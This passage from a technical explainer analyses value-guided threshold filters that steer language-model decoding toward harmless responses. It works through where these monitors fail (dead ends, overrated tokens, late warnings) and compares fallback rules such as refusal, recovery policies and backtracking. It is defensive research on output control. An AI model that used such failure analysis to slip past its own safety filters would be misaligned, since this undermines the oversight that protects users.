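If the text so far has an exact value v of at least c, the averaging property keeps Z at or above (v − c)/(1 − c). The chance of a fallback at the next position is therefore at most

((1 − v)/(1 − c))ᴷ.

With a threshold of c = 0.5 and K = 40 candidates, the upper bound on the probability that every candidate fails the filter is about one in a trillion when the text so far has a value of v = 0.75, 1.5% at v = 0.55 and 45% at v = 0.51. The actual probability can be arbitrarily close to this bound. For example, a text with a value of 0.51 might have one possible next token, with a probability just over 0.02, that always leads to an acceptable ending, while all the others have values just under 0.5. Forty draws would often miss the only token that passes.

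With exact values, some next token always passes when the current text has a value of at least c, so Z cannot be zero at such a position. No token can pass only if the prompt itself has a value below c or an earlier fallback left the text below c. Einbinder and colleagues assume that Z is above zero at every position the filtered policy can reach, and call this mild when c is not too large relative to V. For exact values, the assumption matters only at the first token.

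The filter can still accept some tokens when a prompt's value is below c. The text in the five-token example has a value of 0.26, well below the threshold, but an acceptance mass of 0.22. The bound gives no guarantee for such a prompt, and the outcome depends on whether the base policy is reasonably likely to produce an opening that raises the value above c, such as the start of a refusal.

A learned estimate can produce dead ends anywhere in a response, because its value for a text may differ from the average of its values after the next token. The estimate that lags one token behind the true value does this. In the example from the first section, the text so far has a value of 0.75, token A leads to a value of 0.9, and token B leads to 0.4. The lagging estimate gives both tokens 0.75, so both pass a threshold of 0.5, and the base policy chooses B 30% of the time. After B, every candidate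 for the next token scores 0.4 and the filter rejects them all, however many are drawn. Since all the candidates are tied, the fallback returns an ordinary sample from π.

Near-certain tokens are another likely source of dead ends. Lipkin and colleagues give an example from constrained generation, where no word may have more than five letters and the text so far is "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every earlier token was allowed, but the model now puts nearly all of its probability on completing "mortgage", which is too long. Ordinary text often has similar positions in the middle of a word or set phrase, where one continuation has almost all the probability.

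An exact value function causes little trouble where one token has nearly all the probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds almost no new information, so it can lower the exact value by at most about 0.01. V̂ can fall by more. If it falls by 0.05 on the second half of a word when the text was only just above c, the filter rejects a token with 99% of the probability. Drawing more candidates then helps little, because most of them are the same token. When one failing token has a probability of 0.98, all 40 candidates are that token 45% of the time.

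When all K candidates are rejected, it is hard to tell whether no token can pass or the draws were unlucky. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the number of rejections carries information about Z, the probability that a draw is accepted. However, 40 rejections in a row are weak evidence that Z = 0, because they also happen 67% of the time at Z = 0.01 and 13% of the time at Z = 0.05. Running the same prompts with different values of K is more informative, since a larger K reduces fallbacks only where some token can pass.

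### Measured fallback rates

Einbinder and colleagues ran this comparison with budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 candidates. The table shows some of the fallback rates they measured.

| Dataset | α | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 | K = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.45 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.65 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
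| HH-RLHF | 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.095 |
| BeaverTails | 0.45 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| BeaverTails | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.060 |

The team tested five values of α on each dataset. On HH-RLHF at α = 0.85, the rate is about 70% at every budget. In the other 14 combinations of dataset and α, it stays below 10%, and its average falls only from 4.5% with 10 candidates to 4.1% with 80.

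The team does not say whether the rate counts tokens or responses, but it is probably the share of responses with at least one fallback. Every rate is a multiple of 0.005, or one in 200, and the standard errors match those for a yes-or-no outcome on 200 prompts. For a rate of 0.70, the expected standard error is 0.032, which is the published figure. If this interpretation is right, the rate could reach 0.70 even if the filter failed at very few tokens. In a 200-token response with the same risk at every position, a 0.6% chance of fallback per position would be enough.

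On that reading, the rate also estimates the distance between the sampler's responses and the filtered distribution, averaged over prompts, wherever a filtered distribution exists. The sampler matches the filtered policy to within a few percentage points at moderate α, but mostly doesn't follow it closely at α = 0.85 on HH-RLHF.

Because these rates stay flat, most fallbacks probably come from dead ends under V̂, where almost no token passes, rather than from too small a candidate budget. If the typical fallback came from one position with Z = 0.05, its probability would drop from 0.60 with ten candidates to 0.017 with 80. Even with Z = 0.005 at one position per affected response, the rate of 0.70 would fall to about 0.49, a drop far too large for sampling error to hide.

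This inference is weaker if the rate is the share of responses with at least one fallback, because a response with many difficult positions can have a fallback at every budget. For a 90% chance of at least one fallback at K = 80, a response would need about 140 positions with Z = 0.05, which seems unlikely, but only four with Z = 0.01. The data are therefore consistent with either positions where no token passes or clusters of positions where about one token in a hundred does. In both cases, the acceptance mass is so low that a budget of 80 makes little difference.

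The rates also don't show how many dead ends come from errors in V̂. The threshold at α = 0.85 is high, and some prompts may have true values below it, so even an exact value function could reject every first token. The position of the first fallback in each response would help to identify the cause. With exact values, a first fallback after the first token happens only when some token would pass but, by chance, none of the sampled candidates does, so it is never a dead end.

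It is also unclear why HH-RLHF differs so much from the other datasets at α = 0.85. On all three, this setting makes the threshold c so high that about 85% of acceptable responses score below it at some point. One possibility is that, for many HH-RLHF prompts, c is higher than the classifier's score for every likely continuation. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high α because it does little to preserve the base model's behaviour.

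The team found no discernible effect of K on harmlessness or helpfulness. On HH-RLHF at α = 0.85, the judge rated 93.5% of responses harmless with 10 candidates and 95% with 80, a difference of about one standard error. These rates are among the highest in the experiment, even though about 70% of the responses probably contain a fallback. With a threshold this high, a token that fails the filter can still have a good chance of leading to a harmless response, so a large deviation from the filtered policy need not make the output less safe.

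## What to do when no candidate passes

When all K candidates at a position fail, the sampler needs a fallback rule. Einbinder and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest value estimate. The sampler could also keep an ordinary draw from π, score the whole vocabulary, stop, switch to another policy, or erase some of the text and try again. These rules differ in the distribution they produce, what they guarantee, and how much computation they need.

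### Keeping the highest-scoring candidate

At a dead end, this rule is best-of-K selection on V̂. If the threshold in the five-token example rises to 0.9, even D fails, and the sampler returns D whenever it is among the K candidates. This happens with probability 1 − 0.93ᴷ.

| Token | Value | Base policy | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
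| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 | < 0.001 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Average value | | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| KL from π (nats) | | 0 | 0.58 | 1.32 | 2.40 |

If an operator raises K because the budget seems too short, the output moves closer to the filtered policy where some tokens pass. At a dead end, where no token passes, the filtered policy is undefined, and a larger K only moves the output further from π.

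Picking the maximum also favours tokens whose scores are too high. Suppose 40 different candidates all have a true value of 0.30, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate is 0.41 on average, but the chosen token's true value is still 0.30.

That does no harm when the candidates are equally good, but it does when the errors are larger than the real differences between them. If the classifier mistakenly gave A an estimate of 0.85, the sampler would return A 94% of the time with four candidates and almost always with 40. The average true value would be 0.13 with four candidates and 0.10 with 40, well below the base policy's 0.26. Taking the first token that passes is less affected by this problem, because a token scoring far above c has no advantage over one scoring just above it.

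With exact values, the sampler still does at least as well on average as the base policy. But the kept token leaves the text's value below the threshold, so the averaging property no longer ensures that any next token passes.

If the text has a value v below c, the averaging property also limits the acceptance mass at the next position to at most v/c, since otherwise the passing tokens alone would raise the average above v. With c = 0.5, that limit is 0.5 for v = 0.25 and 0.1 for v = 0.05. If π wrote the rest without a filter, the chance that the value ever got back to c would be at most v/c, and at least v because every acceptable ending has a value of 1. For v = 0.25, that is between 25% and 50%. The sampler does better than π because it keeps choosing the best of K, but one fallback makes another more likely, so fallbacks probably come in runs.

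### Keeping an ordinary draw

The simplest alternative is to draw one more token from the base policy π and keep it whatever its score. The output distribution then mixes the filtered policy, with weight 1 − (1 − Z)ᴷ, and π, with weight (1 − Z)ᴷ. Its distance from the filtered policy is (1 − Z)ᴷ⁺¹ rather than (1 − Z)ᴷ because the extra draw may also pass. At a dead end, the output distribution is π.

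With exact values, both parts of the mixture have at least the base policy's average value, so the full response is at least as likely to be acceptable as one from π. This rule also ignores V̂ once the candidates have failed, so a single overrated token cannot receive all the probability. The ordinary draw gives an average true value of 0.26 both when the classifier overrates A and when its estimates are right. The highest-score rule gives 0.10 at K = 40 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. The better rule therefore depends on whether V̂ can accurately rank tokens that it has rated as bad.

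### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The program can score every token in the vocabulary. If any token passes, it can compute Z and sample exactly from the filtered policy. If none passes, the position is a dead end according to V̂. Botta and colleagues note that, with a perfect verifier, scoring every token at each position solves their generation task in a number of verifier calls equal to the vocabulary size times the output length.

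Checking every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 800 times as many scores as checking K = 40 candidates. Each score also needs the language model's hidden state after that token. But the sampler has to run the full check only where K candidates have failed, and other exact methods need less computation.

A more basic problem is that the exact answer can be a bad one. If only one token passes, the filtered policy returns it every time, even if its base probability is one in a million. That token could easily be the end-of-response token. A judge of harmlessness would presumably accept an empty response, so with exact values the end-of-response token passes at the first position for any prompt. Chat models give it almost no probability there, so the loop would almost never draw it. A full check would find it, and if nothing else passed, the user would get an empty reply.

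Errors in V̂ cause a similar problem. If the classifier wrongly passes one bad token in 10,000, about three of the 32,000 tokens will pass at a dead end, and those three will share all the probability. The error rate is likely to be higher among rare tokens, because the classifier's training data contained few examples of them. An operator could limit both problems by setting a minimum for Z and treating any position where Z is below it as a dead end.

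### Stopping or refusing

When no token passes, the sampler can cut the response off without further computation, but if the values are exact, the judge will always reject the result. The value after the end-of-response token is the judge's label for the text as it stands, so that token would have passed if the text were acceptable.

A system that stops when no candidate passes has to withdraw what it has written and send a fixed refusal instead. Responses that never reach this fallback are unaffected. If the judge always accepts the refusal and the values are exact, every response is acceptable for any K, which is a stronger guarantee than the highest-score rule can give.

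Refusing the whole response makes the model less useful. It also delays the output, because the user can't see any text until the response is complete. If the fallback rates that Einbinder and colleagues measured are fractions of responses, this rule would refuse about 5% of prompts at α = 0.45 and K = 40, and 68% on HH-RLHF at α = 0.85. The limit α on false interventions would still hold, but a false intervention that might have removed only a few words of an acceptable response would now remove all of it.

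Refusing can also be unsafe when a model acts in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that declines to act while steering a car towards an obstacle. In the paper's driving simulation, a monitor that stopped the run when it predicted a collision had the lowest failure rate, but only because the run ended before the crash. The car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor.

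### Handing over to a recovery policy

Pandya and colleagues propose training a second policy whose only task is to get back to safety. Their system, ReGuard, is a small Llama model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes. It learns how far from failure the best possible sequence of actions would stay. The same learned function serves as the monitor, which determines when to step in, and the recovery policy, which determines what to do. To write an action, ReGuard adds a multiple of its safety score to an ordinary model's logits. This sum has the same form as the Gibbs policy.

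When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, did so in 40%. In a shopping task where the agent had to bring a cart under budget, ReGuard succeeded in seven of eight cases, but so did GPT-4o with no special training.

Recovery also depends on an early enough warning. The team trained another recovery policy with privileged information about the simulation, and it reached the goal in 82% of runs when it did all the driving. It hardly improved the success rate when combined with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, because the crash was often unavoidable by the time the monitor reacted. In principle, the value function V can warn earlier because it predicts how the complete response will turn out.

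V is also limited as a trigger for recovery because it assumes that π finishes the response, so a low value doesn't show whether another policy could still rescue the text. If V is exact and the recovery policy reaches an acceptable ending at least 95% of the time from every position where it takes over, then at least 95% of all responses are acceptable. An operator could estimate how often recovery succeeds by recording positions where the sampler fell back, letting the recovery policy finish from each one and having the judge label the results. ReGuard's estimate of this was poor because its monitor detected only 56% of the cases in which recovery later failed.

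A chat system would need to train and run a second model, and the recovered part of the response would follow that model's distribution instead of π.

### Erasing recent tokens

A dead end may be the result of a choice several tokens back. No choice of next token can undo that, but erasing can.

The version that is easiest to analyse erases everything and starts again from the prompt. If the sampler restarts only at true dead ends, and otherwise draws until a token passes, the output follows the filtered distribution conditioned on never reaching a dead end, so the relative odds of the finished responses do not change. With a finite K, the sampler also restarts when all K draws fail even though some token would have passed, which slightly favours responses that needed fewer draws. If 5% of attempts fail, a response takes 1.05 attempts on average. At the 68% measured on HH-RLHF, it would take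 3.1 if every prompt had the same failure rate, and more in practice because a few prompts would fail nearly every time. The sampler would therefore need a cap on restarts and one of the other rules to apply when it reaches the cap.

Botta and colleagues erase only a few tokens. Their algorithm has a stride B, the number of tokens to erase, and a quota Q, the number of times it may do so in one response:

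1. Draw a token from the model and add it to the text.
2. If the verifier rejects the text and some quota remains, erase the last B tokens, including the new one, and reduce the quota by one.
3. Fill the gap with B new tokens, taking the model's most probable token each time.
4. Return to step 1. Once the quota runs out, keep every token.

One test of backtracking used a small transformer that had learned to write strings of balanced brackets. Most brackets in the training data were round, while those in the test prompts were mostly square. On prompts that the model had previously completed wrongly, ordinary sampling was right 33% of the time. Backtracking with a trained verifier raised this to 42% with one erasure of two tokens, and to 92% with up to four erasures of six tokens each. On 10,000 new prompts, up to four erasures of four tokens each reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200.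 With top-p sampling at 0.9, which already removes many mistakes, backtracking reduced errors from 240 to 179.

The gains were smaller on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function. The score was the share of requested tests that were both correct and distinct.

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 |
| Random verifier, Q = 4, B = 4 | 0.663 | 0.027 |
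| Trained verifier, Q = 4, B = 4 | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Trained verifier, Q = 10, B = 4 | 0.692 | 0.025 |
| Trained verifier, Q = 4, B = 10 | 0.622 | 0.046 |
| Perfect verifier, Q = 4, B = 4 | 0.719 | 0.022 |

The improvement over ordinary sampling is only slightly more than one standard error. At a temperature of 1.2, where the model makes more mistakes, backtracking raised the score from 0.27 to 0.44, a difference much larger than the noise. Using a random verifier gave no improvement, so the benefit comes from erasing in the right places. Erasing more did not help, and Botta and colleagues suggest that each rewrite gives an imperfect model another chance to make a mistake.

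This method adds little computation, since four erasures of four tokens add at most 16 rewritten tokens to a response. It doesn't guarantee anything about the output distribution, and the greedy rewriting in step 3 biases the output toward the model's most probable text. If the erased tokens were already the most probable ones, step 3 restores them, and the sampler returns to the same position where no candidate passed. Redrawing them at random would avoid this, although Botta and colleagues found greedy rewriting more accurate.

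### Generation as a random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues make backtracking exact with VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial responses. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability ½, a technical device that ensures convergence. Otherwise it picks one of these moves, with probability proportional to the weight:

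- Erase the last token, with a weight of V̂ for the current text.
- Add a particular token, with a weight of π(token) × V̂ after the token.

At the empty response it can only add, and at a finished response it can only erase.

When V is exact, the averaging property makes the weights of all the forward moves add up to the value of the current text, which is also the weight of erasing. The walk therefore goes back half the time, even when nothing is wrong. If the text is worse than estimated, the forward weights add up to less and erasing becomes more likely.

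In the earlier example, the lagging estimate scores both token A and token B at 0.75 and gives their true values, 0.9 and 0.4, only one token later. After B, erasing has a weight of 0.75 and the forward moves have a total weight of 0.4, so 65% of moves go back. After A, the share is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.9), or 45%. The late information therefore makes VGB more likely to leave B, where the threshold filter would be stuck.

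The output is exact even if V̂ is wrong on unfinished text. Once each text's moves are scaled by its base-policy probability, moving between a text and its one-token extension has the same weight in both directions, π(extended text) × V̂(extended text). In the long run, the walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of the moves that touch it. A finished response has only one such move, so the walk visits it in proportion to π(response) times its label. Unacceptable responses therefore have zero probability, and acceptable ones keep their base-policy odds. Errors in V̂ on unfinished text change how long the walk spends there, but not the odds between finished responses.

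VGB targets the acceptable-ending distribution, so it replaces the threshold filter rather than adding a fallback rule to it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB converges fast if it has the true label for every finished response and every value estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. Without true labels, or with errors that are small only on average, they prove only that most responses that should be common are not too rare in the output.

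The walk is slow because, with exact values, each move is equally likely to add or remove a token. It takes H² moves on average to complete a response of H tokens for the first time, or 40,000 moves for 200 tokens. The proven bound for the full algorithm grows as H³. The paper's implementation stops at the first finished response, a possible source of bias acknowledged in the paper.

In experiments, VGB's samples matched the target modestly better than those from token-by-token sampling. With a Qwen model writing Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were indistinguishable on the variety of types and the share of distinct outputs. VGB needed more computation on most tasks, though it was faster on an artificial task where the value was hard to learn at many positions but obvious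 at others.

### Precedents in reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers used a threshold filter, with the same fallback, several years before Einbinder and colleagues. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a "safety critic" to estimate the probability that a robot will eventually fail after a given action. They obtained the filtered policy by setting the probability of every action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold to zero and renormalising the rest. Their critic assumes that the filter stays on for later actions, whereas V assumes that π continues without one, so the critic is less pessimistic than V about situations where the filter can still prevent failure.

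Srinivasan and colleagues' safety proof assumes that every safe state has a safe action. In practice, their program draws k actions and discards the unsafe ones. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. They report that such actions typically steady the robot but limit the reward it can collect in the rest of the episode. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about a third as often with the critic as without it, but this result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the fallback contributed.

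*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that redraws until an action passes. The implementation instead draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even when many pass. In the five-token example with c = 0.5, this rule would return D 99.9% of the time, compared with 32% under the filtered policy.

Choosing the lowest of 100 risk estimates can favour actions whose risk is underestimated, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to overestimate risk. The training objective raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy proposes and lowers it for actions in the recorded data, so actions with little evidence behind them get higher risk estimates. Adding the same amount to every estimate would not help, because the ranking would stay the same. For V̂, the equivalent would be to lower the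 score of tokens that rarely appeared in similar training text.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for insulin dosing and robot navigation that uses the same fallback. The controller scores every action in a small fixed set, so it can't miss an admissible action through unlucky sampling. It takes the admissible action with the highest expected reward, or the action with the lowest predicted risk if none is admissible.

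*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that rule out dead ends in advance. These methods count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to also has a safe action, so a system that starts in a safe state always has a safe action available. This requires a reliable model of how the system behaves. An exact V would give text generation the same property. With V̂, the sampler would have to look one position ahead for every candidate.

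Some methods in the survey replace an agent's unsafe action with a random safe one, and others use a failsafe controller. For a language model, a token chosen uniformly from all those that pass the filter would usually be nonsense, but a recovery policy or a fixed refusal could serve as the failsafe.

The case for the highest-score rule is weaker for text than in these precedents, because a language model can erase its last ten tokens with little extra computation, as long as the user has not seen them. A falling robot can't take back its last step and has to do something, so the least risky action is the obvious choice.

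### Matching the rule to the cause

If no candidate passed because the candidate budget was too small, the sampler should draw more. The result stays exact if it keeps the first one that passes. A second, larger batch is probably enough, since the measured fallback rates suggest that few positions would benefit from more draws.

If no candidate passes just after a token was accepted, this points to an error in V̂. The classifier may have scored the text so far too high, in which case the sampler should erase some of it. Or it may be scoring the next tokens too low, for example in the middle of a word, in which case an ordinary draw from π is harmless and erasing wastes work. Drawing a few more tokens from π and scoring again could help distinguish these cases. If the score recovers, that suggests the error was temporary, while a score that stays low suggests the problem lies in the earlier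 text.

In the remaining case, the prompt's true value is below c and hardly any opening passes. There is nothing to erase at the first token, and more draws would rarely help. The highest-score rule is reasonable here if V̂ can rank openings, because it would pick the start of a refusal over the start of a harmful answer. If a single harmful answer would do serious damage, a fixed refusal is safer, because it does not depend on how the classifier ranks tokens it has already rejected.

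## Exact samplers that score fewer tokens

Plain redrawing scores the same token many times when π is peaked on a failing token. Suppose one failing token has a probability of 0.99, thousands of rare failing tokens share 0.009, and the passing tokens share the last 0.001. The loop then needs 1,000 draws on average, and about 990 of them are the same token, which needs to be scored only once because its value estimate doesn't change.

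### Removing each rejected token

Adaptive rejection sampling deletes each rejected token from the distribution, renormalises and draws again. The name comes from a 1992 paper by Gilks and Wild, and Lipkin and colleagues use the method for language model tokens. In the five-token example, rejecting A leaves tokens with a total probability of 0.50, so the chance that the next draw passes rises from 0.22 to 0.44. Rejecting B next raises it to 0.88.

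The accepted token still follows the filtered policy. Let ψ be the total base-policy probability of the tokens rejected so far. Each remaining token y now has probability π(y)/(1 − ψ), and the passing tokens together have Z/(1 − ψ), because the loop never removes a passing token. If the next draw passes, it is therefore y with probability

[π(y)/(1 − ψ)] / [Z/(1 − ψ)] = π(y)/Z.

The factor 1 − ψ cancels, so the result does not depend on which tokens the loop rejected. The loop can reject each failing token only once, so its length has a fixed upper limit.

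To find the mean number of scored tokens, take one failing token y and ask whether the loop ever scores it. It does so exactly when y comes up before any passing token. Draws of other failing tokens don't affect this, because removing them scales up y and the passing tokens by the same factor. The first draw that is either y or a passing token is y with probability π(y)/(π(y) + Z). Adding this up over the failing tokens, and adding one for the accepted token, gives

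mean number of scored tokens = 1 + the sum over failing tokens of π(y)/(π(y) + Z).

In the example, the three terms are 0.50/0.72, 0.25/0.47 and 0.03/0.25, so the mean is 2.35, compared with 4.55 draws for the plain loop.

The plain loop's mean, 1/Z, is the same sum with each term replaced by π(y)/Z, the average number of times the loop draws y. The two terms are nearly equal when y is much rarer than the passing tokens combined. When y is much more common than they are, π(y)/Z can be very large, while the adaptive term always stays below 1. Lipkin and colleagues call a failing token a distractor if its probability is comparable to Z or higher, and most of the saving comes from these tokens. The peaked case above has one distractor, and the mean falls from 1,000 to about 11. If 30,000 equally likely failing tokens shared the 0.999 instead, the mean would fall only to 968.

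Storing scores gives the same average saving. A plain loop that reuses the stored estimate when a token is drawn again scores each distinct token once, and new tokens come up in the same random order as in the adaptive loop. The plain loop still makes the repeated draws, but a draw takes far less computation than a score. The two loops behave differently with a candidate budget, because each repeated draw in the plain loop uses up one of the K candidates.

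### The same order from a single sort

Instead of removing tokens one at a time, a program can draw the whole order at once. It computes ln π(y) for every token, adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each, and sorts the tokens by the sum, from highest to lowest. Each random number is −ln(−ln u), with a fresh u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sample is the first token in the sorted list that passes the filter.

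This works because it is equivalent to a race in which each token y finishes after a random time, exponentially distributed with rate π(y). Token y finishes first with probability π(y). Exponential times are memoryless, so after each finish, each remaining token finishes next with probability proportional to π(y). The finishing order is therefore a sample without replacement. The negative log of a token's finishing time is ln π(y) plus Gumbel noise, so sorting tokens from highest to lowest noisy log-probability puts them in order of finishing time.

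*FlashSampling* (2026) uses the first token in this order as an ordinary draw from the model, and points out that the program then doesn't need to compute the softmax, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the order unchanged. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) proves that the probability of a given order for the first k tokens is the product of each token's share of the probability left after the earlier tokens are removed. In the five-token example, the order A, B, C has probability 0.50 × 0.25/0.50 × 0.15/0.25 = 0.15.

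Knowing the order in advance lets a program score several candidates in parallel. In the version Lipkin and colleagues describe, when one token passes, the program cancels the checks on later tokens but waits for those on earlier ones, since an earlier token that passes takes precedence. Accepting whichever token passes soonest would favour tokens that are quick to check.

### A budget of distinct tokens

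If the sampler stops after K distinct tokens instead of K independent draws, the fallback becomes less likely. The table gives the fallback's probability in the five-token example.

| K | Independent draws | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0 |

With four distinct tokens a fallback is impossible, because only three tokens fail. In general, each rejection raises the chance that the next candidate passes, so the fallback probability is at most (1 − Z)ᴷ, its value for independent draws. The fallback probability still equals the total variation distance from the filtered policy. The limit α on false interventions also holds, because the first candidate is drawn as before.

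The gain is largest at positions where the token distribution is peaked. In the case with one failing token at 0.99 and Z = 0.001, a sampler limited to 40 independent draws falls back 96% of the time. A sampler that draws 40 distinct tokens almost always draws the dominant token first and can't draw it again. Each later candidate passes with probability of about 0.1, so this sampler falls back less than 2% of the time.

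Einbinder and colleagues used independent draws, so the flat fallback rates they measured could come from true dead ends or from peaked positions like this one. Rerunning the same prompts with 40 distinct candidates would distinguish these causes, because only the fallbacks at peaked positions would disappear.

At a dead end, where every token fails the threshold, drawing distinct candidates makes the highest-score fallback return the top-scoring token more often. If the threshold in the example is 0.9, so that even D fails, the sampler returns D 25% of the time with four independent draws. With four distinct tokens it returns D 75% of the time, since D is missing only when it comes last of the five. This helps if D is the best token but does harm if V̂ overestimates its value.

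Distinct rejections also give a firm upper bound on the acceptance mass Z. If the rejected tokens have total probability ψ, then Z is at most 1 − ψ. After one rejection at the peaked position, Z is certain to be at most 0.01, whereas hundreds of independent failures could only make that likely.

### Estimating the acceptance mass

Sequential Monte Carlo needs an unbiased estimate of Z at every position. The obvious estimate, one divided by the number of draws, is biased. In the five-token example, it averages 0.43 for the plain loop, almost twice the true value of 0.22.

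For the plain loop, a second run removes the bias. The program keeps the token from the first run, draws until another token passes, and uses 1/(n + 1) as the estimate, where n is the total number of rejections in both runs. Further runs make the estimate less noisy.

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) is Lipkin and colleagues' version for the loop that removes tokens:

1. Run adaptive rejection sampling until a token passes. Keep that token, and record the number of rejections n₀ and their total base-policy probability ψ₀.
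2. Start a second pass with the rejected tokens still removed and the accepted token back in the pool. Continue until a token passes, which may be the same one, and count the new rejections n₁.
3. Estimate Z as (1 − ψ₀)/(n₀ + n₁ + 1).

The estimate uses ψ₀ as well as the counts because removing a common token makes later passes more likely than they would be under π. To see why the estimate is right on average, suppose only one token fails, with probability 0.78, and Z is 0.22.

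| What happens | Probability | Estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Both passes accept at once | 0.0484 | 1 |
| Only the second pass has a rejection | 0.1716 | 0.5 |
| The first pass has a rejection | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Weighting the estimates by their probabilities gives 0.0484 + 0.0858 + 0.0858 = 0.22. No single estimate is close to the true value, so one run gives little information about one position. The weights in sequential Monte Carlo only require the estimates to be correct on average.

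The second pass takes less work than the first because the first has often already removed the most likely distractors. If r(y) = π(y)/(π(y) + Z), the mean number of checks for both passes together is 2 plus the sum of 2r(y) − r(y)² over the failing tokens. In the five-token example, this is 3.91 checks, compared with 9.09 for two runs of the plain loop.

When Z is tiny and many failing tokens are individually likely, even the adaptive loop can run for a long time. Lipkin and colleagues describe a variant that stops when the rejected probability passes a limit, then draws one more token and keeps it whether or not it passes the check. If the kept token fails, it gets an estimate of zero, so sequential Monte Carlo drops that response. The variant isn't an exact sampler, but its stopping rule is a sensible alternative to a fixed K, because stopping after rejecting 99.9% of the probability means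 that passing tokens have at most 0.1% of the probability at that position.

### Measured checks, time and accuracy

Lipkin and colleagues found that AWRS typically needed two or three checks per token on a task where the output had to match a complex text pattern. The minimum is two, one for each pass, so the model's first choice was already valid at most positions. AWRS needed more checks where the constraint ruled out much of the model's probability.

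On the same task, token masking, which checks the entire vocabulary, took 6.91 seconds per example, while adaptive rejection without the second pass took 0.13 seconds. Accuracy was 97.8% with masking and 99.3% with adaptive rejection. Because both methods sample from the same distribution, this difference should be due to chance. Masking was too slow to run on the other four tasks.

The next table compares adaptive rejection with the unconstrained model, again without the second pass.

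| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, adaptive | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to SQL | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.79 → 1.07 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 2.37 → 3.78 |
| Goal inference | 0.032 | 0.180 | 1.07 → 0.77 |
| Molecule design | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.10 → 0.13 |

Filtering increased running time by 12% to 59% on four tasks. It reduced running time on goal inference, probably because valid outputs tend to end sooner. The checks ran in plain Python code that the team describes as relatively unoptimised.

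All of these constraints are yes-or-no checks written as ordinary programs. Comparing a learned score with a fixed threshold is also a yes-or-no check, so the proof, the cost formula and the estimate of Z all apply to the value filter. The timings don't apply, because a SQL parser needs only the text, whereas V̂ needs the language model's internal state after each candidate, which requires running the model for every check. The figure of two or three checks should hold for a mild filter, which accepts nearly every first draw, but may not hold for a strict one.

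The check must also give the same result each time it is run on the same token. Suppose token X has probability 0.9 and a random rule accepts it half the time, while token Y has probability 0.1 and always passes. Plain rejection returns X with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If the loop removes X after one rejection, it returns X only 45% of the time. The rule from cascade reward sampling and the sampler for the Gibbs policy both accept at random, so neither can use adaptive rejection in this form.

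### Scoring the whole vocabulary

An ordinary value head returns one number for one text, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes a separate pass for each token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) notes that a model that processes text only from left to right can store its earlier computations, so each pass processes just the new token. Scoring 40 candidates at each of 200 positions then requires processing 8,000 tokens, compared with several hundred thousand when reprocessing the whole text each time.

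A different head avoids the separate passes by using the text so far to score every possible next token at once, just as the language model outputs a logit for each. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind, called FaRMA, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. On a summarisation dataset, generating a response with FaRMA took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that call a reward model once per candidate.

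Rashid and colleagues train FaRMA's score for a partial response to equal the highest score among its possible extensions, so it predicts the reward of the best possible ending rather than estimating V. They regard dependence on the base policy as a flaw. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 4. The average reward is higher after the second opening (4 versus 0), but only the first can lead to the best response.

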